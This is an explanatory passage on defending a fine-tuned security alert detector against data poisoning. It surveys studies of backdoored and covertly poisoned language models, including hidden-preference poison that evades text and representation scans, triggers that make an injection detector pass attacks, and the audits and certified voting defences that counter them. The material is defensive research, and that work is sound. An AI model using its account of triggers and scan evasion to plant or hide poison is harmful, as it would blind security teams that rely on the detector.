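A team can also look for poisoned examples by checking each example's loss during training. The loss is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the desired output, so it is high when the model gives that output a low probability. A loss filter removes the examples with the highest loss. Poisoned examples should still have a high loss partway through training, because the model is expected to learn the ordinary task faster than the poison.

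Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, tested filtering out high-loss examples on poison that teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group or topic. They fine-tuned Llama-7B for six passes through 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Removing the half with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poison, about the same as removing half at random, so about 1% of the remaining 5,000 examples would still be poisoned.

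Al Mamun and colleagues suspect that refusals have a low loss because the model had already learned to refuse harmful requests, and learned from the poison only when to refuse. If so, loss filters are weakest against poison that reuses something the model can already do. For the alert model, outputting the single word "benign" would be one such behaviour.

A distinctive trigger can also lower the loss, because it makes the label easy to predict. *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2025) found no poisoned examples among the 1,000 with the highest loss. The attack had poisoned about 2% of the data, so a random 1,000 would have contained about 20. Removing many high-loss examples also made the model less accurate.

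A filter for unusually low loss might catch that kind of poison, but it would also flag templated alerts, as a low-perplexity scan would. High loss is a better sign of isolated labelling errors, which contradict many similar examples and have no trigger to explain the wrong label.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. For a training example *z* and a test example *z*′, the influence is

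I(*z*, *z*′) = −∇L(*z*′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*).

Here L is the loss and ∇L is its gradient, which lists how the loss changes as each weight changes. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the final weights. A negative result means giving *z* more weight in training would lower the loss on *z*′.

The same calculation can estimate the effect of deleting an example. The earlier model, which learns a single tendency *t* by minimising squared error, settles at the poisoned fraction, 0.4, when trained on four poisoned examples and six clean ones. The gradient for one poisoned example is 2(0.4 − 1) = −1.2, H is 2, and there are ten examples, so deleting it changes *t* by an estimated −1.2/(2 × 10) = −0.06, to 0.34. Retraining without the example gives 3/9, or about 0.33.

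For a language model, the main obstacle is the size of H. It has one row and one column for every weight, so a model with 8 billion weights has an H with 64 quintillion entries. Practical methods approximate H by treating the layers separately. These methods are less accurate than the small example suggests, because the derivation assumes that the loss has a single well-defined minimum, which isn't true of neural networks.

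The choice of test examples matters as much as the approximation. Poison with a trigger mainly affects inputs that contain the trigger, so it may have little influence on the clean examples a defender has. Li tries to avoid this problem by changing the meaning of the test examples, for instance by putting "Not:" in front of a film review. The influence of a normal training example should then change sign. A poisoned example that links a name to the answer "positive" should keep the same strong influence, because the changed test example still contains the name.

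With one such change, the scan flagged 653 examples, of which 23 (3.5%) were poisoned. Li had chosen the 100 test examples that contained the most poison keywords. A defender would need to know the trigger to do this, although the paper describes the method as needing no knowledge of the attack.

Combining six changes worked much better. On 1,000 film-review examples with 3.3% poison, one version flagged every poisoned example, and 66% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. A stricter version, which required different kinds of change to agree, found 91% of the poison with no false positives. The calculation took up to four hours on one high-end graphics processor for T5-small, which has fewer than 100 million weights. If the time grows in proportion to the data, 100,000 examples would take more than two weeks.

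The results on other models were weaker. On TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, Li tested with 5% of the data poisoned and didn't have enough memory to run the combined version. A simple threshold found all the poisoned examples, but only 5.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, which implies that it flagged about 85% of the dataset.

Li also poisoned 1% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on it. Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, but only 15 of the top 100 were. After Li removed those 100 and retrained, the model no longer produced the attacker's phrase. This is surprising because GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so some 60 poisoned examples should have remained. Retraining with 100 random examples removed instead would have shown whether the scan's selection made the difference.

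Influence functions work better on poison without a trigger, because such poison takes effect on ordinary inputs. Thota and Nilizadeh poisoned summaries by reversing their sentiment, adding abuse, changing facts or introducing social bias. Their scan first measures each training example's average influence on 1,000 clean documents and keeps the top 20% as candidates. It then checks these for the four kinds of manipulation, for example by comparing each summary's sentiment with its document's.

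With 10% of the data poisoned, the top 20% contained between 71% and 86% of the poison, depending on the model and the attack. Well over half of these candidates were clean, so the second stage had to remove many clean examples. Of the examples still flagged after that stage, 86% to 96% were poisoned. Thota and Nilizadeh also report finding 84% to 94% of the poison, but this is higher than the share that reached the second stage, so it is probably a percentage of the poison among the candidates only. In that case, the whole scan found about 60% to 80% of all the poison.

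The second-stage checks, like a reviewing model's criteria, have to cover what the attacker did. A check for sentiment or abuse wouldn't reveal that an alert had been falsely labelled "benign".

The influence calculation took 14 minutes for the smaller models and about three hours for the larger ones. Thota and Nilizadeh then tried to remove the poison's effect by training the model to do worse on the flagged examples, which took another 14 minutes and corrected 85% of the poisoned behaviour. Deleting the poison and retraining took 18 minutes and corrected all of it, so training against the flagged examples has little advantage for a small model.

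An attacker who knows about the scan can choose poison with less influence. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the poisoned examples evenly over high, medium and low influence, the reported detection rate fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. Rarer poison would also be harder to find. If 250 of 100,000 examples were poisoned and the top 20% still held 86% of them, the second stage would have to find about 215 poisoned examples among 20,000.

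## Poison that passes data scans, and checks on the trained model

A scan measures some property of the training examples, such as a strange word, a high loss or an unusual representation. Poison can change what the model learns without having any of these properties, so an attacker who can guess what the scan measures can look for poison that scores normally. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2022) showed that attackers can evade filters this way on simple classification tasks. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) showed the same for scans of representations, using backdoor attacks on image classifiers in which the representations of poisoned examples lie among those of clean ones.

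Most scans also use less evidence than training does, because they judge each example separately. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 52% of poisoned answers and 50% of clean ones. Finding it in one answer is almost no evidence that the answer is poisoned. But about 5,200 of 10,000 poisoned answers would contain it, compared with 5,000 of 10,000 clean ones. That difference is four standard deviations, and a model trained on all the poisoned answers could learn it.

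### A hidden preference that scans missed

In *Phantom Transfer*, first published in February 2026 and later revised, Draganov and colleagues tested defences against this subtle kind of poison, in which ordinary answers pass on a hidden preference. The targets were Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. Models fine-tuned on clean answers named the target as their favourite 0.25% of the time, averaged over 32 runs, while models fine-tuned on the poison did so 51% of the time.

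The text scans in the study worked well on cruder poison. They found every planted nonsense word, and a reviewing model given a description of the attack caught all 1,035 answers written in a secret code and flagged none of 1,035 ordinary ones.

For the hidden preference, no text scan flagged more than 6% of the poison. A word-frequency scan flagged 4% to 5% of it, and 3.6% of a clean dataset. A reviewing model with no description of the attack flagged at most 1.2% of the poison but 7.8% of the clean dataset. Extra information barely helped. The word-frequency scan still flagged at most 5.4% of the poison when it had a clean version of the same dataset for comparison, and a reviewing model that knew the target and the method flagged at most 5.8%.

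Deleting the flagged examples therefore changed little. Averaged over four models and four targets, attack success was 47.7% after the informed review and 55.7% after deleting a random tenth of the data. Having another model reword every answer lowered it to 35.9%. Draganov and colleagues call both reductions marginal, which understates the effect of rewording. On GPT-4.1 Mini, an OpenAI model, the preference for Reagan was 24% after rewording and 78% after random deletion, but the preference for the UK was higher after rewording, at 52% compared with 36%. The researchers trained each combination only once, so the individual figures are uncertain.

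They also tried the four representation scans and a classifier trained on the poison itself on data for GPT-4.1 Mini. The table shows how often the model still named the target.

| Target | No treatment | Random tenth deleted | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation forest | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% | 34% |
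| Reagan | 76% | 78% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% | 56% |
| Stalin | 65% | 59% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% | 0% |
| UK | 46% | 36% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 36% |

After the four representation scans, attack success was still 30% to 82%, not clearly lower than after random deletion. The classifier was trained on labelled samples of clean data and all four poisons, which no real defender would have. It sorted test examples into five classes with 40% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers deleted everything it didn't label clean, but this stopped only the Stalin attack. The amount of data left doesn't explain the difference, since 9,346 examples remained in the Stalin dataset and only 4,266 in the UK one.

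### How much these failures prove

The datasets were entirely poisoned unless stated otherwise, apparently including those used for the representation scans. A scan for outliers needs a clean majority to compare against. If every example is poisoned, deleting the outliers leaves a smaller dataset that is still entirely poisoned. The guarantee that Tran and colleagues proved for spectral signatures covers only datasets that are less than half poisoned. The scan results therefore don't show whether the four scans would find the same poison if it made up 10% or 40% of the data.

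Draganov and colleagues also took the representations from a different source than the original methods did. They used a ready-made model for comparing sentences instead of a model fine-tuned on the poison, which made their versions of activation clustering and spectral signatures weaker.

The failures of the other defences are more informative, because word counts against a clean reference, a reviewer with a full description of the poison and a classifier trained on labelled poison can all work even if most of the data isn't clean. The informed review and the rewording also failed against a version with a trigger, in which half of the data was clean.

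Planting a preference is very different from making a detector miss an attack, though, and none of the study's experiments planted a wrong verdict on a particular kind of input. The closest it came to testing something other than a preference was training Llama-3.1-8B to claim that it was smarter than people or other models. The model made such claims 100% of the time after poisoning and 10% after clean fine-tuning. A detector learns its verdicts from labels, and a false label is an error that a reviewer could find, unlike a slight bias in wording. It is not yet known whether hidden poison could make the alert model miss a particular kind of attack.

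The attack's strength depends on the poisoned share of the data, so a few hundred poisoned examples among 100,000 would probably have little effect. The attack may also fail for a given target. When Draganov and colleagues tested it on the 12-billion-weight Gemma-3 with 30 public figures as targets, the poison raised mentions by more than 10 percentage points for only six.

The poisoned models also did worse on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after fine-tuning on clean answers written by Gemma-3, but only 23% to 36% after fine-tuning on poisoned answers from the same model. With answers written by GPT-4.1, the drop was smaller, from 70% to between 56% and 63%. A team could notice the drop if it had a model fine-tuned on clean answers for comparison.

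The result is most worrying for a team that gets its whole fine-tuning set from one supplier or one model. The poisoned share could then be close to 100%, and reading the examples may not reveal anything, even to reviewers with a good idea of what to look for.

### Questioning the trained model

One response to poison that passes data scans is to examine the trained model instead of the data. Poison does harm only if it changes the model's behaviour, and a tester can look for that change directly, even if the poison looks innocent.

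Draganov and colleagues asked the models with a planted preference for Reagan a few open questions, such as "What's your favorite thing?", and had GPT-5 judge whether anything seemed wrong. GPT-5 flagged a concern in 100% of evaluations of the poisoned models and 30% of those of an unpoisoned Gemma-3. At that rate, a team that fine-tuned a clean model every month and checked each one once would get three or four false alarms a year.

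The alarm also gave little information about what was wrong. GPT-5 detected deliberate steering of the model's opinions in at most 60% of evaluations, depending on the model, and mentioned Reagan in at most 40%.

Questioning did much worse on most of the backdoored models, which favoured Catholicism only when the question mentioned Reagan. It raised concern in 20% of evaluations for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini and none for OLMo-2, an open model, compared with 10% for the unpoisoned Gemma-3. We would expect such low rates if the questions don't contain the trigger.

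For the backdoored Gemma-3, the figure was 80%. This is the only like-for-like comparison, since the control was also a Gemma-3, and questioning looks more effective in it than in the overall result. But every figure is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten evaluations per model. The poisoned models had also learned to answer very briefly, and if the control had not, that style alone might have raised concern.

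Other audits were less useful. One asked the model to continue sentences such as "My loyalty is to". It raised concern about the poisoned Gemma-3 in 60% of evaluations when the model had no backdoor and 50% when it had one, compared with 40% for the control. Another audit used Petri, a tool in which one model questions the model being tested at length and another grades the conversation. With Petri's standard instructions, the poisoned models without a backdoor scored 6.2 to 7.8 out of 10 for needing attention, and the control scored 6.4.

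### Comparing the model with its base

A team that fine-tunes an existing model usually still has the original, called the base model. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, published in October, use it to look for poison that makes a model insert the attacker's content whenever it does one kind of task, such as writing a short verse. The auditor doesn't know the task or the content and doesn't see the training data. The method has four steps:

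1. The base model writes up to 64 tokens in reply to each of 4,229 prompts, which cover 141 tasks.
2. Both models read these replies, and the auditor records the probabilities that each gives to the next token at every position.
3. The auditor averages the difference between the two models over each task and selects the three tasks with the largest averages.
4. On those tasks, both models write 90 new replies. The auditor searches for a string of up to six words that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's replies and in none of the base model's.

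The third step measures the difference by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the two models give the next token the probabilities *p* and *q*, and *m* is the average of the two, it is

D = ½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*),

where the sums run over all possible tokens. With logarithms to base 2, D is 0 if the models agree completely and 1 if they share no possible token. If one model gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10% and the other gives them 10% and 90%, D is about 0.53.

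Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 108 Llama-3.1-8B models on 1,000 clean examples each, plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The attack succeeded in 53 models, meaning the planted content appeared in at least 60% of replies on the target task. The audit identified the right task for 45 of these 53, and for 56 of all 108. It flagged one of 30 clean models and, depending on the random choices made when generating the replies, one or two of another 48.

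The comparison with the base model kept false alarms low. When the researchers specified the task to search and left out the comparison, the search flagged 107 of the 108 poisoned models but also 28 of the 30 clean ones, because ordinary replies to the same task share many phrases. With the comparison, it flagged 64 of the poisoned models and none of the clean ones. The false alarms in the full audit came from phrases that harmless fine-tuning had introduced, such as "make sure" in summaries of dialogues.

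Limiting the search to three tasks also reduced false alarms. Searching all 141 tasks flagged 21 of the 30 clean models, because each extra task is another chance to flag a model wrongly.

Access to the models' internals didn't improve the audit much. Differences in output probabilities put the target task among the top three for 73 of the 108 models, while differences in internal states did so for at most 29. Internal states worked for all 108 only when the auditor also had clean models fine-tuned on the same tasks.

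The audit can also miss poisoned models. When Sun and colleagues removed the target task from the list of 141, it classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It also missed an attack that rotated among five names for the same thing, because no single name appeared often enough. Checks designed to find triggers can miss models poisoned without one. A tool that tries to reconstruct a model's trigger found it in two of four backdoored models but flagged none of the 18 tested models that had a poisoned task and no trigger.

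The string search would not help the alert team, because their model's harmful output is the single word "benign", which the base model also produces, so there is no new string to find. The difference in probabilities could show which kinds of alerts the model now treats differently, but legitimate fine-tuning is meant to change those answers too.

### Testing a poisoned detector

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, May 2026) tested a model much more like the alert detector. The model labels messages to an AI system as harmless or as "injections", which are attempts to override the system's instructions. The attacker publishes it as a LoRA adapter, so the defender has the weights but not the training data.

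One injection detector used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with an adapter trained on 546 clean examples. When 25 poisoned examples were added to the training data, the detector let through every injection that began with a citation of a particular internet standard. Its accuracy on ordinary messages was 95.7%, the same as without the poison.

Lelle's behavioural check puts various phrases in front of known injections and measures how many the detector passes. If *r*ᵢ is the share passed with phrase *i*, the score is

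gap = max(*r*ᵢ) − mean(*r*ᵢ).

In an adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples, every injection got through with the most effective phrase and 32% got through with the average phrase, a gap of 68 percentage points. In a clean adapter, the gap was about 2 points.

Lelle set the threshold at the highest gap among four clean adapters, 2.5 points, and tested 30 adapters trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. The check caught all 30 even when the list lacked the exact trigger, as long as the list included citations of other standards in the same series. Without those citations, and with the threshold adjusted for the shorter list, it caught 25. The five it missed were trained with fewer than 20 poisoned examples, and backdoors trained on so few often failed anyway.

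A trigger made of ordinary words was much harder to find. The model learned most of the phrase rather than one distinctive part of it, so unrelated phrases had almost no effect. When the list contained no similar phrase, three poisoned adapters had gaps of 1.9, 2.5 and 3.1 points, compared with 2.9 for a clean adapter.

The claim of zero false positives is weak because it is based on four clean adapters. A fifth from the same process would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than all four. In the experiment with the ordinary-word trigger, a clean adapter scored 3.1 points on the full list, above the original threshold of 2.5, though that list was longer.

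Lelle also looked for signs of poisoning in the weights, without running the model. For each of the 196 weight matrices that the adapter changes, the check computes the typical size of the change,

‖BA‖ / √(*dk*),

where ‖BA‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of BA, and *d* and *k* are its numbers of rows and columns. The score is the standard deviation of these sizes across the matrices. All 30 poisoned adapters scored higher than all four clean ones, but the lowest poisoned score was only about 1% above the highest clean one.

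This threshold didn't work for other adapters. On a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, a random poisoned adapter scored higher than a random clean one only about 65% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On the original model, the threshold set for adapters with *r* = 16 missed all three poisoned adapters with *r* = 8 and flagged all three clean ones with *r* = 32. A defender would need several clean adapters with the same base model and settings to set a new threshold. All the clean adapters also learned from the same dataset, so the study doesn't show whether a harmless change in the data could raise the score by 1%.

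The behavioural check carried over better to the 7-billion-weight model. With its original threshold, it flagged all six poisoned adapters and passed the clean one.

The alert team could adapt this check to its own detector. It has an advantage over Lelle's defender because many likely triggers are values in known fields, such as user names and servers. The team could test 200 verified attacks with each of the company's 500 user names, for a total of 100,000 alerts. If the detector let through far more attacks under Alice's name than under the others, the team would have found the blind spot without knowing anything about the poison. The test would miss a server name that the attacker is saving for later. Testing combinations also quickly becomes impractical, since 500 users and 300 servers make 150,000 pairs. Swapping names would not reveal a blind spot for one method of stealing passwords,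 so the team would need verified examples of that method to find it.

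## How voting over data subsets works and what it guarantees

Voting works without finding the poison, which scans and audits can miss if their designers didn't anticipate it. The team trains many models on separate parts of the data, so that each poisoned example reaches only one of them, and uses the answer that most of them give. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) proved how much poison such a vote can withstand, whatever the poison looks like.

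### One partition, one model, one vote

Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) has three steps:

1. Divide the training data into *k* partitions. A hash function turns each example into a whole number, and the remainder after dividing that number by *k* determines the partition.
2. Train one model on each partition, separately from the others.
3. Give each new input to all *k* models and take the most common answer. A fixed rule settles ties. Levine and Feizi number the possible answers and choose the one with the lower number.

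Levine and Feizi hashed each image by summing its pixel values. The alert team could hash the text of each alert with SHA-256. If *k* is 50, an alert whose hash leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 50 goes to partition 17, whatever else is in the dataset.

Suppose the team instead gave the first 2,000 of its 100,000 alerts to one model, the next 2,000 to another, and so on. An attacker could then change all 50 partitions by inserting a single alert at the top of the file, which would push one alert across each boundary.

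Training must also be repeatable, so that the same partition always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each partition before training and fix the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. They use a different seed for each partition, which makes the models less likely to share mistakes.

For the guarantee to hold, no training step can depend on the whole dataset. Levine and Feizi found that the image-training method they started from rescaled images with constants calculated from the entire training set, so a single poisoned image could have affected every model. They fixed this small error by recalculating the constants for each partition. Similarly, if all 50 models start from the same pre-trained model, the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data.

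### The theorem and its proof

For a given input, let *n*(*c*) be the number of models that give the answer *c*, and suppose *c* wins the vote. Define

ρ = ⌊ ( *n*(*c*) − max [ *n*(*c*′) + *t*(*c*′) ] ) / 2 ⌋,

where the maximum runs over every other answer *c*′, *t*(*c*′) is 1 if *c*′ would win a tie against *c* and 0 if it would lose, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The theorem guarantees that the ensemble gives the same answer after any combination of up to ρ insertions and deletions in the training data. This guarantee is the input's certificate.

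If an attacker inserts or deletes one example, only the partition that the hash assigns it to changes. The other partitions produce the same models, which vote as before. One change to the data therefore alters at most one vote, and ρ changes alter at most ρ votes.

Each altered vote can reduce the winner's lead over a rival by at most two, because the winner loses a vote and the rival may gain it. So ρ altered votes can reduce the lead by at most 2ρ. The original winner still wins if its remaining lead is at least 1, or if the lead is 0 and the tie-break favours it. The formula gives the largest ρ for which this holds against every rival.

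The proof makes no assumption about how the models learn, so it holds even if a single poisoned example completely changes the model trained on it.

### Fifty models and sixteen poisoned alerts

Suppose 50 models vote on an alert, 41 for "attack" and 9 for "benign", and ties go to "benign". The formula gives ρ = ⌊(41 − 9 − 1)/2⌋ = 15. The table shows the worst an attacker could do by adding alerts to the training data.

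| Poisoned alerts added | Votes for "attack" | Votes for "benign" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 9 | Attack |
| 1 | 40 | 10 | Attack |
| 15 | 26 | 24 | Attack |
| 16 | 25 | 25 | Benign |

If ties went to "attack", the verdict would survive 16 insertions. This rule would be better for this team because its attackers want the answer "benign". With an odd number of models and only two answers, ties can't happen, so the rule makes no difference.

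Sixteen inserted alerts overturn the verdict only if they land in 16 different partitions whose models voted "attack" and each alert changes its model's vote. If the alerts fell into partitions at random, the chance of reaching 16 such models would be about 1 in 700. An attacker who knows the hash function can improve the odds by rewording each alert until it lands in a suitable partition. Each alert would still have to change a model's vote on its own, whereas the fine-tuned models that Souly and colleagues tested needed dozens of poisoned examples to learn a backdoor reliably.

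The size of the ensemble limits the certificate, because even a unanimous vote of *k* models is guaranteed to withstand at most *k*/2 changes to the training data. To guarantee a result against 90 insertions, the number that was enough to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, the team would need at least 180 models that all agreed. With 100,000 alerts, each model would train on only about 560, which would probably make it less accurate.

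### Altered examples and changed labels

If an attacker alters an existing example, the theorem counts this as two changes, a deletion of the old version and an insertion of the new one. The new version can have a different hash and be assigned to another partition. One model then loses an example and another gains one, so two votes may change. In the vote of 41 to 9, the certificate covers 15 insertions but only 7 alterations, and 8 alterations could change the result.

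If the hash uses only the text of the alert, a changed label counts once rather than twice, because the relabelled alert stays in the same partition and can affect only one vote. The certificate then covers 15 changed labels, and it still covers 15 insertions or deletions if the attacker makes those instead.

Levine and Feizi also offer a variant that defends against attackers who can change only labels. It sorts all the inputs and assigns them to the partitions in turn, so the partitions are almost equal in size. Each model is trained on the labels in its own partition but can also learn from all the other inputs without their labels. This semi-supervised learning helps because a small partition contains few labels. The formula is the same as before, except that ρ now counts changed labels. The theorem assumes that no input appears twice, so the team would first have to merge identical alerts.

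This variant is a suitable defence against a dishonest contractor who can only label the alerts she receives. It gives no guarantee against an intruder who can generate even one new alert, because that alert would shift the position of every alert after it in the sorted list, and all the models would learn from its text.

### What the certificate leaves open

A certificate applies to a single input. The vote on one alert might be 41 to 9, while the vote on the next is 27 to 23 and survives only one insertion. An alert containing a trigger is also a separate input with its own vote. If 41 models recognise an attack under Alice's name, the certificate protects that verdict against a backdoor based on her name, but it doesn't cover an attack under another name.

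Adding up certificates for individual predictions can make an ensemble look weaker than it is. Suppose three models vote on three attacks, and each time a different model votes "benign" while the other two vote "attack". A single poisoned example could overturn any of the three verdicts, so none of them has a useful certificate. But it couldn't overturn all three, because the one model it affects had already voted "benign" on one of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, calculate the largest number of predictions that the same poisoning can change at once. This number is more informative than separate certificates for a team that wants to know how many attacks it could miss.

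The certificate also protects wrong verdicts. If 41 models call a real password theft "benign" because the training data contains few similar cases, the certificate guarantees that 16 insertions won't correct them. (It is 16 rather than 15 because "benign" wins ties.)

The theorem applies even if the training data is already poisoned when the team counts the votes, because it covers any two datasets that differ by at most ρ insertions and deletions. If the attacker added no more than 15 alerts, a vote of 41 to 9 for "attack" gives the same verdict as the clean data would have given. But if he added 40 alerts in 40 partitions, he may have produced a vote of 41 to 9 for "benign", and that verdict would have a certificate too. The team therefore needs another reason to believe the amount of poison is below the bound, such as limits on how much each person can contribute.

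The theorem guarantees nothing above the bound. The verdict may stay the same with 16 poisoned alerts or with 500, but the certificate doesn't estimate how likely that is.

### Ensembles trained on the same data

Many ordinary ensembles train every model on all the data and vary only the random seed or the model's design. Voting can then correct individual models' chance mistakes, but it gives no guarantee against poisoning, because every model trains on every poisoned example. If 90 poisoned alerts are enough to teach one model to dismiss Alice's attacks, they will probably teach all 50 to do so. The vote would then be 50 to 0 for "benign", but only because all the models had learned from the same poisoned alerts.

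Giving each model a large random part of the data barely helps against poisoning. Levine and Feizi note that earlier work on accuracy recommended training each model on half of the examples. With 50 models, a poisoned example would then reach about 25 of them, and if all 25 changed their votes, a unanimous verdict would become a tie.

Training several models on the same partition makes its vote depend less on chance. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of DPA that trains several models with different seeds on each partition and averages their scores. The average counts as one vote, so a poisoned example still affects at most one vote.

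### Bagging with random subsets

Bagging is an older method for making predictions more accurate. It trains each model in an ensemble on a random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, so the same example can appear more than once in a sample. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that bagging also resists poisoning when the samples are small. They define the ensemble's prediction as the answer that a model trained on a random sample is most likely to give.

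Suppose the dataset has *n* examples, each sample consists of *s* draws, and the attacker alters *r* examples. A sample avoids all the altered examples with probability (1 − *r*/*n*)^*s*. In the worst case, every model whose sample contains an altered example switches from the winner to the runner-up. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the winning answer and the runner-up before the attack, the verdict stays the same as long as

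*p*₁ − *p*₂ > 2 − 2(1 − *r*/*n*)^*s*.

With 100,000 alerts, samples of 2,000 and probabilities of 82% and 18%, up to 19 alterations are guaranteed not to change the verdict. DPA with the same shares of the vote guarantees this for only 7 alterations if each one can affect two partitions. In bagging, an altered example counts once because its content does not affect which samples include it. Jia and colleagues prove that no larger guarantee is possible without assumptions about how the models learn.

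However, there are far too many possible samples for the team to calculate these probabilities exactly, so it has to estimate them by training a limited number of models. If 41 of 50 models vote "attack", the true probability could be as low as about 61% at a 99.9% confidence level, and the certificate shrinks from 19 alterations to 5. With 1,000 models and 820 votes for "attack", the certificate would cover 16 alterations, but training 1,000 models on 2,000 alerts each takes 20 times as much work as training 50.

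The certificate is then correct only with high probability. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) point out that the risk of error accumulates when a service handles an unlimited number of inputs. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a team that receives 10,000 alerts a day should expect about ten wrong certificates daily. DPA doesn't have this problem because its theorem uses the actual vote count instead of estimated probabilities.

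### Finite Aggregation with overlapping subsets

Wang and colleagues' own method, Finite Aggregation, also gives certificates without a risk of error, but it uses each example to train several models. It hashes the data into *kd* small partitions, builds *kd* training sets from *d* partitions each, and trains a model on each set. Each model still trains on about 1/*k* of the data, as in DPA, but the team has to train *d* times as many models.

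Each small partition feeds *d* known models, so the team can check how those models voted. If an attacker poisons the partition to help a rival answer, each of those models that voted for the winner can reduce its lead by two votes. A model that voted for a third answer can reduce the lead by one, and a model that voted for the rival can't reduce it. To find the certificate, the team adds up the possible damage from each partition, starting with the most harmful, until the total would overturn the result.

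Wang and colleagues give an example in which six DPA models classify a picture of a cat. Three vote for cat and one each for dog, deer and bird. A single poisoned example could turn a cat vote into a dog vote, leaving cat and dog tied at two votes each. With *d* = 2, there are 12 models, and the same proportions give cat six votes and the other classes two each. Suppose every small partition is used to train two models that vote differently. One poisoned example can then remove at most one cat vote while adding two dog votes, so cat still wins by five to four.

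The alert detector would gain less, because it has only two answers and the vote is one-sided. With *k* = 50 and *d* = 5, the same shares would give 205 votes for "attack" and 45 for "benign". The 45 "benign" models are trained on at most 225 of the 250 small partitions, which leaves at least 25 partitions that feed only "attack" models. An attacker needs 16 of these to force a tie, so the certificate remains at 15 even with five times as many models.

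### Run-off elections

In a run-off election, each model first votes for the answer it scores highest. Every model then votes again between the two leading answers, choosing the one it scores higher. Unlike DPA, this method takes into account how models that first voted for another answer score the top two.

Suppose the alert models cast 26 votes for "password theft", 14 for "benign" and 10 for "ransomware". If ties go against "password theft", a simple vote survives 5 insertions, since a sixth could make the count 20 to 20. If 8 of the 10 "ransomware" models choose "password theft" in a run-off against "benign", the result is 34 to 16, which would take 9 insertions to overturn.

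The attacker could also interfere with the first round. He could push both "benign" and "ransomware" ahead of "password theft" to keep it out of the second round, but this would take 10 insertions. Or he could replace "benign" with "ransomware" as the runner-up, perhaps by taking votes away from "benign", and then make "ransomware" win the second round. If "password theft" would also beat "ransomware" by 34 to 16, this plan needs at least 9 insertions. Rezaei and colleagues calculate a lower bound for each route and use the smallest, which is 9 in this example, so the verdict survives 8 insertions instead of 5.

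A run-off needs no extra training because it uses the scores of models the team has already trained. It also works with Finite Aggregation. But it doesn't help a detector that answers only "attack" or "benign", because with only two possible answers, both always reach the second round and every model votes as before.

### Counting contributors instead of examples

If the team partitions by example, a single dishonest contributor's examples can reach every model. Choosing the partition by a hash of the contributor's ID puts all of that contributor's examples in the same partition, so they can change only one vote.

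*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) applied this idea to federated learning, in which phones or organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. It trained models on random subsets of the participants and proved that a limited number of malicious participants can't change the ensemble's prediction. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a version that hashes user IDs into separate groups and trains one model per group. This version's theorem has the same formula and tie rule as DPA's, but ρ counts malicious participants, so the guarantee holds however many examples each of them poisons and even if they tamper with the training on their own devices.

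The proof also applies to an ordinary dataset stored in one place, so a vote of 41 to 9 for "attack" would survive any 15 corrupted contributors, even if each had supplied 1,000 false labels. Each contributor's ID must be permanent, as in FLCert, so that nobody can choose a new partition by changing it.

As with a cap on contributions, one person with many accounts can get around this limit. Cao and colleagues note that an attacker can use one powerful computer to simulate many phones, and 16 accounts could be enough to overturn the 41-to-9 vote.

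The team also has to decide who counts as the contributor. Several people may influence the same alert, including the intruder who caused the event and the contractor who labelled it. If the team partitions by labeller, a dishonest contractor can affect only one model. But the intruder's events can still reach every model, because different contractors may label them. Partitioning by the server that produced the alert would limit an intruder who controls only a few servers, but it would spread each contractor's labels across many models.

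A company with few contributors gets a small ensemble. Suppose ten analysts label the alerts and the team trains one model on each analyst's work, with ties going to "benign". If all ten models vote "attack", corrupting up to four analysts can't change the verdict. If the vote is 7 to 3 for "attack", the verdict is safe against only one corrupted analyst. A model trained on the work of an analyst who labels few alerts, or only one kind of alert, will also be poor, but its vote counts as much as any other.

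Dawson, Umer and Polikar (2022), in *Contributor-Aware Defenses Against Adversarial Backdoor Attacks*, use semi-supervised learning to deal with the shortage of data. They train one model per contributor on that contributor's labelled images and everyone else's images without labels. A false label then reaches only one model. They tested the method on images but gave no certificate, and the DPA proof doesn't apply to it, because a malicious contributor's images still reach every model. Dawson and colleagues expect the other models to treat the trigger as meaningless noise, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

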